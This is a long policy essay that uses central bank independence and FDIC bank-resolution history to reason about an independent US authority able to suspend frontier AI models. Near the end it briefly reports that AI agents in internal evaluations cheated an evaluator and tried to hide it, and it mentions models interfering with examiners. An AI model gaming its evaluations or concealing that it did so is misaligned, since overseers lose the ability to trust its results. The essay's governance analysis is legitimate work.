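The AI equivalent of Rogoff's banker is an authority whose heads weigh catastrophe more heavily than the public does. In the earlier illustration, an official suspends a model if w × p × L + B > C, with L = 1000. If C, the immediate cost of suspension, were 25 or more, even a patient official with w = 1 would not suspend a careless developer's model, which carries a 2 percent risk.

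An authority with w = 2 and B = 0 values suspension at 40 and would suspend the model. The developer foresees this and buys the precautions that cut the risk to 0.2 percent. The authority then values suspension at only 4 and does not suspend the model.

A tough authority can make mistakes about risks that the developer could not have removed. Take C = 15 and a model that carries a risk of 1 percent although its developer did everything possible. The authority with w = 2 counts the expected loss of 10 as 20, which is more than 15, so it suspends the model and society loses 15 to avoid an expected loss of 10. It makes the same mistake whenever such a risk lies between 0.75 and 1.5 percent. Rogoff's banker similarly responds badly to shocks that nobody caused.

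The economist Robert Hall made a related point in his published comment on Debelle and Fischer's paper. A judge is tempted to be lenient because the crime has already happened and no sentence can deter it. Tough judges would solve this, Hall wrote, but they "might convict the innocent".

Toughness can even remove the incentive it is supposed to create. Suppose that precautions would cut the risk only from 2 percent to 1 percent, with C still at 15. A decider with w = 1 suspends the careless developer's model (20 against 15) and spares the careful one's (10 against 15), so the developer buys the precautions. The authority with w = 2 suspends both (40 and 20 against 15), so the developer has no reason to buy them, just as it would have none under an opportunist. The candidate who fears the risk most is therefore not necessarily the best head for an AI authority, and anybody making the choice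 would need some idea of how much risk developers can remove.

Walsh's approach would be to appoint heads with w = 1 and penalise them for leaving a careless developer's model running. With C = 25, a penalty worth 6 to them would be enough, since 20 + 6 is more than 25. They would not suspend a careful developer's model that still carried a 1 percent risk, because they would face no penalty for leaving it running. This gives society the deterrent without the wrongful suspensions. But somebody would have to establish afterwards that the developer was careless, which is much harder than looking up the inflation rate.

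A fixed penalty also fails if the temptation to do nothing varies. A penalty of 6 is too small once C reaches 30, for instance because China has just released a better model. Herrendorf and Lockwood studied the monetary version of this problem in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* and found that a conservative banker is still worth having when the inflation bias varies in ways that contracts and targets cannot fully offset. Some extra fear of catastrophe may therefore be useful in the heads of an AI authority, even if Congress also gives them good incentives.

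### Independence and inflation across countries

The best-known evidence comes from Alesina and Summers (1993), *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, which compared sixteen rich OECD countries. Those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, but independence had hardly any connection with growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Other economists called independence a free lunch, since it seemed to lower inflation without harming the rest of the economy. Textbooks still print the paper's chart of average inflation from 1955 to 1988, as in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

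*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers up to 72 countries, 51 of them developing, between 1950 and 1989. It scores sixteen features of their central bank laws from 0 to 1, covering the governor's appointment and dismissal, who decides monetary policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on its lending to the government. Overall, West Germany scored 0.69 for the 1980s, the United States 0.48 and Norway 0.17.

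The study also counted how often the governor changed, since laws can differ from practice. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and lasted about one year on average.

The study found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries. It estimated that a move from Norway's score to West Germany's would lower inflation by about 3 percentage points. The actual difference between the two countries in the 1980s was 5 points. In developing countries, legal independence had no measurable connection with inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors had a strong one. The estimate implies that a country with 10 percent inflation would have about 21 percent if it started replacing its governor every two years instead of every five. Argentina, Peru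 and Nicaragua had above-average legal independence and some of the worst inflation in the world.

The link between governor turnover and inflation may partly reflect inflation causing turnover, because a governor who presides over high inflation is likely to be sacked. Cukierman and colleagues tested this by using data from each decade to predict the next, and found that turnover and inflation each predicted the other. They describe a vicious circle in which inflation erodes the bank's independence and the loss of independence produces more inflation.

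Nearly all of the legal result that Cukierman and colleagues found came from the limits on lending to the government, which matters for anyone drafting a statute. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant, and neither did the bank's stated objectives. Debelle and Fischer ran a similar test with a different index and seventeen industrial countries. They also found that the appointment rules did not matter, while the bank's freedom to set interest rates and refuse to finance the government did. Unlike Cukierman and colleagues, they thought that a legal duty to pursue stable prices helped too. These estimates are rough because there are so few countries, and when they put all three features into one regression, none had an effect clearly different from zero.

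If the same pattern held for AI, Congress should worry less about how long the authority's heads serve than about what they can do without permission and what politicians can demand of them. But governors in the rich countries nearly always stayed for five years or more, whatever the law provided. The comparison therefore shows little about what happens when a president is determined to remove a governor, as Donald Trump was when he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board.

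### Did credibility make disinflation cheaper?

If people believe that a central bank will bring inflation down, they should accept smaller wage increases straight away, and the bank should not need a deep recession. In the same way, a threat that everyone believes does not have to be carried out. Of the theory's predictions, this one matters most for AI, because the authority is meant to change what developers do before anything goes wrong.

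The evidence goes against the idea that a more independent central bank can bring inflation down with less lost output. Debelle and Fischer compared the United States with West Germany, whose central bank, the Bundesbank, had the better reputation for fighting inflation. Between 1980 and 1984 the United States reduced inflation by 8.8 percentage points and lost output worth 16.2 percent of a year's GDP, or about 1.8 percent for each point. Between 1981 and 1986 West Germany reduced inflation by 6 points and lost 21.2 percent, or about 3.6 percent for each point. Across industrial countries, those with more independent central banks also lost more output in recessions.

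Debelle and Fischer had no satisfactory explanation for this. They noted that financial markets seemed to believe the Bundesbank but wage bargainers apparently did not, and concluded that independent banks have to prove their toughness repeatedly "by being tough". Different countries may have faced different shocks, but New Zealand's experience was similar, and together the two cases make it unlikely that developers would believe a new AI authority when it opened. The authority might have to suspend a model first, and it would be under pressure to do so even if no model on the market deserved it.

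### Societies that dislike inflation

The most serious objection to the evidence is that something else may cause both independence and low inflation. Germans who remembered the ruinous inflation of the 1920s wanted stable prices and set up an independent central bank. They would probably also have punished any government that let prices rise quickly, so the bank's independence may explain little of Germany's low inflation.

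Adam Posen developed this objection in the 1990s, arguing that central banks can fight inflation only where a powerful group backs them, usually the financial sector. In his view, politically strong banks and investors obtain both low inflation and an independent central bank, and a law on independence has no practical effect where they are weak. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared countries while allowing for other possible causes of inflation, such as openness to trade and the government's need for revenue. They found that these factors mattered a good deal and that central bank independence mattered relatively little.

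Debelle and Fischer accept that a country's dislike of inflation shapes its central bank. But they argue that, however strong that dislike is, the country does better with a suitably conservative bank than with one that simply shares the country's preferences. This conclusion comes from their model, and the data cannot confirm it.

It is unclear who in AI would play the part of Posen's bankers. Developers and their investors are the richest organised group with an interest in the decision, but they would often oppose the authority. Insurers, or companies that fear AI-assisted hacking, might support an authority that suspended dangerous models. Many people worry about AI, but they are less organised than a banking lobby.

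### Where reform made a difference

From the late 1980s, enough countries changed their central bank laws for economists to compare inflation before and after. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) cites a count of 266 reforms between 1985 and 2012. Developing countries made 236 of them, and about three quarters of all the reforms increased independence.

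In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) expected the effect of central bank independence to depend on how far a country's institutions already restrained its politicians. Where restraints are strong, policy is usually tolerable and a reform has little to correct. Where they are very weak, the rulers ignore the reform. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995 and later had one of the worst inflations in history. A reform should therefore help most in between, where politicians are free enough to cause inflation but can't disregard the law.

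The data mostly fit this. Inflation fell after reforms in countries with middling restraints and hardly changed in countries with strong ones. The results for countries with weak restraints are less clear, and Acemoglu and colleagues could not rule out an effect as large as in the middling group. They also warn that these are correlations, since countries choose when to reform and often make other policy changes at the same time. Argentina, for example, had pegged its currency to the dollar shortly before it made its central bank independent.

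The United States has strong restraints on its president by that study's standards, but a country's overall score can hide large differences between policy areas. American law specifies in detail how the government may close a bank but almost nothing about how it may suspend an AI model. For AI, the restraints on the president are closer to the middle of the scale, or perhaps the bottom, so the country's strong overall score does not necessarily mean that an independent AI authority would change little there.

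Later studies have reached different conclusions. In a 2010 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan concluded that journals had favoured positive findings, but that a real effect remained after correcting for this. Reviewing earlier work, Baumann and colleagues mention studies that found the effect only in certain periods or only in developed countries.

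Baumann and colleagues used methods from medical statistics to address a problem in earlier work. High inflation can lead a country to make its central bank independent, and independence can then affect inflation, debt and politics, which in turn affect later decisions about the bank. Researchers who hold these conditions constant may hide part of the effect of independence, while those who ignore them may mistake a cause for a consequence. Baumann and colleagues estimated what inflation would have been if every country had kept an independent central bank for years, compared with no country having one. They found no strong support for the view that long independence necessarily lowers inflation. Independence may still have an effect that they could not detect, because their method needs a lot of data and the number of countries is limited.

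Central bankers are more confident. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, told a Bank of Japan conference in May that there is "extensive evidence" that politicians who control monetary policy find it hard to keep prices stable. He is right that political control is associated with less stable prices, but the research leaves more doubt than he allows about whether it causes them.

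### Delegation or a clear goal?

When governments handed over the decision, they usually also gave the central bank a clearer goal, and many stopped it from lending to them. To measure the effect of delegation alone, one would want to see a minister and then an independent board pursue the same goal.

Britain came close to providing this. In 1992 its government adopted an inflation target of 1 to 4 percent. It kept control of interest rates but published the minutes of the monthly meetings between the finance minister and the governor of the Bank of England. Inflation was already low when the bank gained its independence later in the decade, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out. So a published target and some openness had achieved a good deal without delegation. But when the government announced in May 1997 that it would give up control of interest rates, the long-run inflation rate implied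 by British government bond prices dropped within days. Investors evidently trusted the promise of low inflation more once politicians were no longer responsible for keeping it. This is a single case, but it fits the argument for delegation better than any comparison between countries.

For AI, this suggests that Congress could gain something just by publishing triggers for intervention and requiring officials to explain publicly why they had or had not applied them. An independent authority should be judged by what it would add to those measures, because comparing it with the secret and improvised arrangements of 2026 would overstate its benefits.

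Independence also does not prevent honest mistakes. Kohn says that the Federal Reserve was slow to respond to rising prices in 2021 partly because of a policy framework it had adopted the year before. No president imposed that framework. An AI authority would also be a regulator, and Kohn limits his argument for independence largely to monetary policy because he considers regulation "more inherently political".

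The inflation record is also one-sided as evidence about AI. In monetary policy, politicians are tempted to avoid unpopular measures, which corresponds to forbearance toward an AI developer. They seldom want to be too harsh, so hardly anybody has studied whether an independent central bank stops them from being so. Yet the American events of 2026 gave more reason to worry about overreach and unpredictability than about forbearance. An independent authority might well restrain those too, but the evidence for that must come from outside the inflation record.

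Politicians who lose one means of influence may use another, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. After Colombia and Argentina made their central banks independent in the early 1990s, inflation fell and government spending rose. Colombia's President Ernesto Samper, whose campaign had taken money from a drug cartel, could no longer buy support with newly printed money, as an earlier government had. He apparently bought it through the budget instead, with large pay increases for teachers and other public employees. Similarly, a president who could no longer order a model off the market could still put pressure on its developer through military contracts, export licences and tax inspections. For example, an authority with sole power to suspend models would not have stopped Pete Hegseth from declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk.

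## How failing banks are taken over, and when politicians re-enter

The FDIC is a closer precedent than the Federal Reserve for an authority that might have to step in at an AI developer. Raising interest rates hurts many people a little, while closing a bank takes one company away from its owners, who have lawyers and often political connections.

The FDIC also has a lot of practice. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) counts 3,520 American bank failures since 1933, and only five years without any. Before 1933, winding up a failed bank took about six years and depositors got back only part of their money, so they rushed to withdraw it at the first hint of trouble. Congress designed the modern procedure to be fast.

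### An ordinary receivership

The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes the steps of a receivership, the legal process by which the FDIC takes over a failed bank.

1. The regulator that granted the bank's charter warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. For a national bank this is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury. For a state bank it is the state's banking department. If the bank is slowly running out of capital, the FDIC usually has up to 90 days to prepare. If depositors are already fleeing, it has much less.
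2. FDIC staff go through the bank's books and invite healthy banks to bid for it in secret. The bidders sign confidentiality agreements and study the records online. The failing bank can still try to raise money, and if it succeeds, the FDIC calls off the sale.
3. The FDIC compares the sealed bids with each other and with the likely cost of liquidating the bank. The law obliges it to choose whatever costs the insurance fund least.
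4. The chartering regulator closes the bank, typically on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC takes possession of the premises, records and assets, and transfers the deposits to the buyer over the weekend. About 71 percent of failures since 1933 have ended in a sale of this kind.
5. If there is no acceptable buyer, the FDIC pays the insured depositors itself. If it needs more time, usually because the bank is large or complicated, it can move the business into a bridge bank, a temporary national bank with directors of its own choosing. It can run the bridge bank for two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

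Other creditors then have at least 90 days to file a claim, and the receiver has 180 days to accept or reject it. If the receiver rejects the claim, the creditor has 60 days to go to court. The receiver pays depositors before ordinary creditors, and shareholders last.

The rule that the FDIC must choose the cheapest option can, surprisingly, protect uninsured depositors in full. In an invented example, a failed bank owes its depositors 90, of which 75 is insured, and its assets would bring in 78 after expenses. In a liquidation, the FDIC pays the insured depositors their 75 and takes over their claims. All the deposit claims share the 78 in proportion, so the FDIC gets back 65 and loses 10, while the uninsured depositors lose 2. If another bank offers to take all the assets and all the deposits for a payment of 9 from the FDIC, the FDIC must accept because 9 is less than 10, and the uninsured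 depositors lose nothing.

The receiver has unusually strong legal protection. No other agency, state or federal, may direct or supervise it, and judges may not issue injunctions that stop its work. It can cancel burdensome contracts and prevent other companies from ending a contract merely because the bank has failed. Creditors may sue over what they are owed, but they cannot delay the sale. Banks' premiums pay for the receiver's work, so it need not ask Congress for money before each closure.

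But this protection begins only when the bank closes. The chartering regulator normally decides when to close it, and during the 1980s regulators often delayed.

### Waiting for a miracle

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly to people buying houses. By the late 1970s they had made many long mortgages at fixed rates. Interest rates then rose until thrifts had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned, and many came to owe more than they owned. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, let hundreds of these insolvent thrifts stay open because it hoped they would recover and because their insurance fund did not have enough money to close them all.

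This was forbearance, and it gave the owners a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift has assets of 100 and deposits of 105, all insured. Closing it today costs the fund 5. If it stays open, it can invest in a property scheme with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20. If the scheme succeeds, the thrift is worth 5 and the fund pays nothing. If it fails, the fund pays 25. The owners have nothing left to lose, so they take the bet. Waiting gives the regulator a 50 percent chance of looking wise, but it raises the fund's expected cost from 5 to 12.5.

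Politicians made the delays worse. Liu and Ngo (2014) recount the best-known case in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*. Charles Keating, the chairman of Lincoln Savings and Loan, had made $1.3 million in political contributions to five senators, who intervened on his behalf in 1987 while the Bank Board was investigating Lincoln. Lincoln collapsed two years later, costing the federal government more than $3 billion. The Senate's ethics committee found that three of the senators had improperly interfered, and criticised the judgement of the other two.

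The Bank Board was formally an independent agency, but that did not stop the senators from pressuring it. In 1989 Congress abolished the Board and its insurance fund and created a temporary body, the Resolution Trust Corporation, to close hundreds of insolvent thrifts. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

### A trigger with a deadline

Two years later Congress tried to make forbearance harder at every insured bank. It created prompt corrective action, under which a bank's capital determines what its regulator must do. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. The U.S. Code sorts banks into five tiers by capital.

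| Tier | Capital | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Well above every required minimum | No special measures |
| Adequately capitalised | Meets every minimum | No dividend that would push the bank below a minimum |
| Undercapitalised | Below any minimum | A recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Far below any minimum | At least one strong measure, such as a forced share sale or the dismissal of executives, and no bonuses for them without permission |
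| Critically undercapitalised | Below a separate critical level | A receiver within 90 days, with exceptions |

Regulators set most of the dividing lines between tiers themselves, but Congress barred them from setting the critical level, which marks the lowest tier, below 2 percent of total assets. That level is measured in tangible equity, which leaves out items such as goodwill that would be hard to sell if the bank failed.

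At the 90-day deadline, a regulator may take another action instead of appointing a receiver if it documents why this would work better and the FDIC agrees. That exception lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator repeats both steps. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the lowest tier, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets several conditions. It must have positive net worth, follow its recovery plan, show a profit or improving earnings, and be reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the regulator and the chair of the FDIC must also both certify that the bank is viable.

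Congress left regulators some discretion to wait, but it made waiting laborious and potentially embarrassing. A regulator needs the consent of the agency that would pay for a mistake, and it must put its reasons in writing. The regulator's head eventually has to vouch for the bank.

It also provided for investigations after bank failures. If a bank's collapse costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general normally has to investigate why the bank failed and review how the regulator supervised it. Anyone can request the report. This is a mild version of the penalty that Walsh proposed for central bankers, in which officials risk their reputations rather than their pay. A similar inquiry after every serious AI incident could help establish whether the developer had been careless and whether the AI authority should have acted.

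The tiers also give banks some protection against opportunistic seizure, since a bank can see how close it is to the threshold. But after giving notice and the chance of a hearing, a regulator can treat a bank in unsafe condition as if it were in a lower tier. The FDIC can also close a bank that conceals its records or wilfully violates an order to stop a harmful practice. A law based only on capital would not cover these cases, but each additional ground gives regulators more discretion.

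### Did the deadline reduce losses?

Prompt corrective action had its first big test after 2008, when more than 500 banks failed (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)*, 2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed its performance in 2011. It found that every bank that had gone through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it.

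This is a poor result for a system whose stated purpose is to keep losses low. The main problem was that the trigger relied on a bank's reported capital, which falls only when managers admit that loans have gone bad. By then the bank may be beyond rescue. The office suggested considering other measures of a bank's condition as well. Still, its comparison cannot show what would have happened without any deadline, and regulators might have let many of these banks gamble for years, as thrifts did in the 1980s.

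Silicon Valley Bank later showed the same weakness. It counted as well capitalised until the week it failed in March 2023, because accounting rules let it leave out losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity. A trigger for AI would have the same fault if the authority had to wait until a model had escaped or helped somebody carry out an attack. Even a strict deadline would then start too late.

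### Closures and the election calendar

If politicians influence when banks close, fewer banks should close just before elections. Economists have tested this, and their results are some of the most direct evidence on whether elected officials hold back when a firm should be shut down.

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) studied 164 large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s, 40 of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or remove its licence before an election than after one, even when the study allowed for the state of the economy and the bank. The sample was small and came from countries where political influence over banks might be unusually strong.

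Liu and Ngo asked whether the same thing happens in the United States, using elections for state governor. These are held in different years in different states, on dates fixed long beforehand that a wave of bank failures cannot change. This makes it easier to separate the effect of an election from that of the economy. Their main analysis covers 1,966 failures between 1976 and 2010 and estimates the chance that a surviving bank will fail in the next period. They found that failure was about 45 percent less likely in the year before an election.

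The raw counts show a smaller difference. Between 1934 and 2012, 941 banks and thrifts failed in the 12 months before an election for governor and 963 in the 12 months after. Outside the savings and loan crisis and the financial crisis, the gap was much wider, with 236 failures before elections and 386 after. During the crises, there were more failures before elections than after. This may be partly a coincidence, because most states elected a governor in November 2010, at the end of the worst year for bank failures since the early 1990s. But the 45 percent figure depends on how the model adjusts for the condition of banks and state economies.

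Two further results make political interference a more convincing explanation. The fall in closures was more than twice as large in states where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the legislature, and these states accounted for the whole average effect. Liu and Ngo found no significant effect from how close the election was, although governors in tight races might be expected to delay closures the most. Whether anybody could stop the governor seems to have mattered more, which fits Acemoglu and colleagues' emphasis on how far institutions restrain politicians.

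The gap in ordinary years also seems to be larger among state banks than among national banks. State banks had 115 failures before elections and 267 after, while national banks had 36 before and 56 after. This is consistent with governors working through their own state regulators, although the numbers for national banks are small.

Political pressure can delay federal regulators too. AmTrust, a thrift in Cleveland, missed a deadline to raise capital at the end of 2008, and the FDIC tried to seize and sell it in January 2009. The city's mayor and an Ohio congressman, Steven LaTourette, persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. The FDIC did not take AmTrust over until December, when its common equity had fallen from $943 million to $276 million. The failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion. AmTrust had about $12 billion in assets, so its equity was still slightly above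 2 percent of assets, and the 90-day countdown to a takeover may never have started.

The politicians in the AmTrust case stopped the receivership before it began, when the FDIC's legal protection was weakest, rather than interfering once it was under way. An AI statute would invite the same tactic if it protected the authority after it took control but not while it was deciding whether to act.

### The Treasury Secretary's signature

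Congress has given politicians a formal role when large firms fail, so they do not need to interfere informally. The distinction between large and small firms is older than that law. In 1984 Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest American bank, lost about 30 percent of its funding within ten days. Insurance covered only 15 percent of its deposits, but the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and creditor because regulators feared that the run would spread. A congressman remarked that there was now a new kind of bank, one too big to fail.

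Today a bank rescue on this scale would need the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC depart from the cheapest option when a failure threatens the whole financial system. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the President.

The same three approvals apply under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the government had rescued the insurer AIG and other large companies. Title II allows the FDIC to take over a failing financial company that is not itself an insured bank, such as the parent company of a banking group. The FDIC prefers to take only the parent into receivership. The parent's shareholders and creditors then bear the losses, while its subsidiaries keep operating under a new temporary owner.

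Before using Title II, officials have to consider whether the company is in default or close to it, whether ordinary bankruptcy would seriously damage financial stability, and whether a private buyer is available. They must also weigh the effect on creditors and shareholders and the cost to the Treasury. If the company objects, the Secretary has to petition a federal court in Washington, which has 24 hours to rule. An early Senate draft would have given judges a larger role by having a panel of three bankruptcy judges appoint the receiver at the Secretary's request. Nobody has yet used Title II.

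Involving an elected government in such cases makes sense because a mistake could cause a recession and a rescue may put public money at risk, so voters can reasonably expect to know whom to blame. The European Union likewise lets political bodies object to decisions by its Single Resolution Board.

But the two American procedures use the signature in opposite ways. If the Secretary refuses to sign the systemic risk exception, the FDIC must take the cheapest option, and uninsured depositors may lose money. If he refuses to sign under Title II, the FDIC cannot take over the company. Legislators writing an AI statute would face a similar choice. They could require a politician's signature before the authority spares a developer that has met the trigger, which would guard against forbearance. Or they could require it before the authority suspends a model, which might restrain an overzealous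 authority but would make it easy for the politician to block action by not signing.

### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served mostly technology companies, and more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It also held many long-term bonds, which lost value as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. On Wednesday 8 March it announced that it needed to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and on Friday California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

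Until then, the procedure had worked much as usual. Over the weekend, wealthy investors demanded that the government protect every depositor. One of them was David Sacks, who later became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Runs had begun at other banks, and on Sunday regulators also closed Signature Bank in New York. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended the systemic risk exception for both banks, and the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, approved it after consulting President Biden. The government announced that all depositors at the two banks would get their money, and the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to banks across the country. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the insurance fund about $20 billion, compared with $1 billion or less in most years.

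The FDIC used much of its resolution playbook when Silicon Valley Bank failed, although Zhang says that American regulators "threw out the resolution playbook". Only months earlier, the bank had filed a plan for its own failure that assured the FDIC an orderly sale was possible. The FDIC took control within days, set up a bridge bank and sold the business to First Citizens, a bank in North Carolina. The shareholders were not rescued, and the parent company went into ordinary bankruptcy. The government took the bank from its owners without hesitation, but it flinched when deciding who should bear the losses.

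An AI developer's managers and shareholders would care mainly about losing control, and Silicon Valley Bank's managers and shareholders lost it over a weekend. But a large customer of the developer might conclude from the rescue of the bank's depositors in March 2023 that the government will always protect it from the consequences of choosing a careless supplier.

The case also shows that independent officials are not always firmer than politicians, since the two boards recommended the leniency. Their members had fixed terms and did not face election, but they had to decide over the same frightening weekend as the Treasury Secretary and reached the same conclusion. Protecting officials from elections does not reduce the immediate harm that acting can do, and the prospect of that harm can deter even a patient official.

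### The plan that Switzerland did not use

The panic soon reached Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank with a long record of scandals and poor results. Switzerland seemed well prepared. Its financial regulator, FINMA, had a method for handling the country's largest banks if they failed, and a year earlier it had approved Credit Suisse's emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement". Under its broader strategy for a failing bank, FINMA would have taken charge of the parent company and imposed losses on its investors while the rest of the bank kept running.

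Instead, the government, the central bank and FINMA arranged for UBS, the other large Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse. UBS was reluctant and negotiated hard. The central bank offered about $108 billion in loans, and the government agreed to cover up to $10 billion of losses. The authorities also wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds. UBS gave up the government's loss guarantee in August 2023 without having drawn on it, so the rescue did not end up costing taxpayers much, though nobody could have counted on that in March.

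Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that following the plan would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. Zhang gives a more general explanation. In the first days of a panic, officials cannot tell whether only one firm is in trouble or the whole system is. They know that rescues have calmed panics before, but they have never tried the new procedure on a bank of that size. Because a mistake could put millions out of work and powerful people are calling, only an exceptionally brave regulator would try it then.

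UBS had government help in buying Credit Suisse, and the terms it obtained suggest that it understood how badly the authorities wanted to avoid their own plan. This weakens the argument that Switzerland passed over its plan because a private sale was a better option, although Title II also requires American officials to consider a private buyer before taking over a company.

### Why small cases are easier

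The record suggests that regulators are most insulated from politics when the failing bank is small and the procedure is routine. The FDIC can find a buyer, and few people outside the town notice. The agency pays from its own fund and has closed so many banks that nobody doubts it will close the next one. Even then, regulators may wait until after an election to close a bank. When the bank is large, the procedure is unfamiliar, independent officials are as frightened as politicians, and the law gives the Treasury Secretary and the President a role in the decision.

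This is discouraging for AI, which has only a few frontier developers. An authority could spend years without taking over any of them, and its first case might be one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Zhang would give bank regulators practice by extending the procedures for the largest firms to somewhat smaller ones, whose failure would be disruptive but not catastrophic. Regulators could then gain skill and show that they are willing to act. This resembles Debelle and Fischer's conclusion that central banks earn a reputation for toughness by being tough. An AI authority might similarly use its milder powers regularly, for instance by delaying the release of a model whose developer has missed a testing deadline. This would not teach the authority how to run a company, but developers would have seen it act.

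The FDIC has been trying to make large bank failures more like small ones. In April 2025 it told large banks to focus their plans on a sale over a weekend or a short period of operation while the FDIC looks for a buyer, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Its chairman, Travis Hill, also wants more bidders. In October 2025 he called the current criteria for bidders "too restrictive when it comes to large failures", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process* (2025). More potential buyers would give the authorities a stronger bargaining position than Switzerland had with UBS.

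### Have living wills changed how banks behave?

An unused power can still be worth having if its existence makes firms behave better. Supporters of the Dodd-Frank Act make this argument about living wills, plans in which large financial companies must explain how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. Some scholars expected that writing such a plan would force a bank to notice how complicated and exposed it had become, and to simplify.

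Banks put a lot of work into their plans. The FDIC collected 914 of them from 163 institutions between 2012 and 2023. Zhang cites an official review of the early years, which found that individual companies spent 55,000 to about 1 million working hours a year on their plans, at an annual cost of $500,000 to $105 million. The largest American banks also rewrote their plans around the FDIC's preferred method of putting only the parent company into receivership. A bank with an inadequate plan can face higher capital requirements, limits on growth and eventually an order to sell parts of its business. In December 2016, regulators barred Wells Fargo from certain kinds of expansion until it corrected its plan, which it did within a few months.

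In a 2018 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina estimated that requiring banks to write living wills had raised their annual cost of capital by about 0.22 percentage points. They concluded that investors had become less confident of a bailout and wanted more compensation for the risk. If so, the threat to withhold bailouts had become somewhat more credible without anybody carrying it out. But the estimate predates March 2023, and investors who watched what happened to Credit Suisse may have changed their minds.

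Zhang doubts that living wills improve how banks govern themselves. He argues that large banks, which deal with the same regulators every year, learn to treat the plan as a running cost, and that they have little reason to fear a procedure regulators avoid using. The record of 2023 supports his second point. Living wills do seem to have had some effect, since Wells Fargo corrected its plan under pressure and Cetorelli and Traina's result is hard to dismiss. But Wells Fargo was responding to a limited penalty that regulators had actually imposed. There is much less evidence that any bank took fewer risks because it feared receivership under Title II.

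## Whether an AI authority would meet the conditions that made these bodies work

An AI authority would begin with fewer advantages than central banks and deposit insurers had. Besides independence, those bodies had six, though neither kind has always had all of them. Outsiders could measure whether they met their goal, and they made decisions often enough to earn a reputation. Investors reacted at once if anyone tried to weaken them. They did not have to take a bank's word for its condition, they had staff who could do the work, and the work had little to do with defence or foreign policy.

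### A goal that outsiders can measure

Anyone can check the inflation rate to see whether a central bank has hit its target, but no such figure exists for the danger of an AI model. A closer comparison is financial stability, the other half of many central banks' work, which means preventing banking crises. Andrew Bailey (2026), then governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University, that economists have neglected this half and that independence is harder to justify there.

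The commitment argument is the same in principle, Bailey said, because a government that wants a stable financial system may still be tempted to relax standards to increase lending and growth. But no single number measures financial stability, and success comes "when nothing happens". Because the rules affect particular firms, those firms lobby much harder than anyone does over interest rates. In Bailey's experience, the pressure is strongest when the regulator deals with one firm at a time. Lobbying grows as the last crisis fades from memory, which is when the regulator should be building up defences. Because new rules sometimes need new legislation, the regulator also has to keep working with ministers and parliament. He concluded that independence in this area is not "robust enough".

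All of this applies to an AI authority, which would deal only with individual firms, and very rich ones. It would also have worse measurements than a bank regulator. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. The best models soon reach the top of a test's scale, and the test can then no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a model can change after it has passed. Bank examiners have to watch for dishonest managers, and AI examiners would also have to watch for interference by the model itself. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount that AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

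Bailey suggested that central banks narrow the goal of financial stability to protecting the value of money, so that a pound in one account is always worth a pound in another, though he left open whether this covers enough. An AI statute could similarly require every frontier developer to be able to find and switch off every copy of its models at any time, rather than telling the authority to prevent catastrophe. An inspector could test this ability without knowing exactly how capable the models are. Nguyen and colleagues likewise favour certifying a developer's procedures and monitoring them continuously, rather than certifying a model on one test score. However, a developer could meet such a narrow goal and still sell a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon.

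### Decisions often enough to earn a reputation

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee has eight scheduled meetings a year. An AI authority that reviewed new models could make decisions about as often. If six developers each released two important models a year, it would make twelve decisions. But if only one review in twenty led to a restriction, developers would see a restriction only about once every 20 months.

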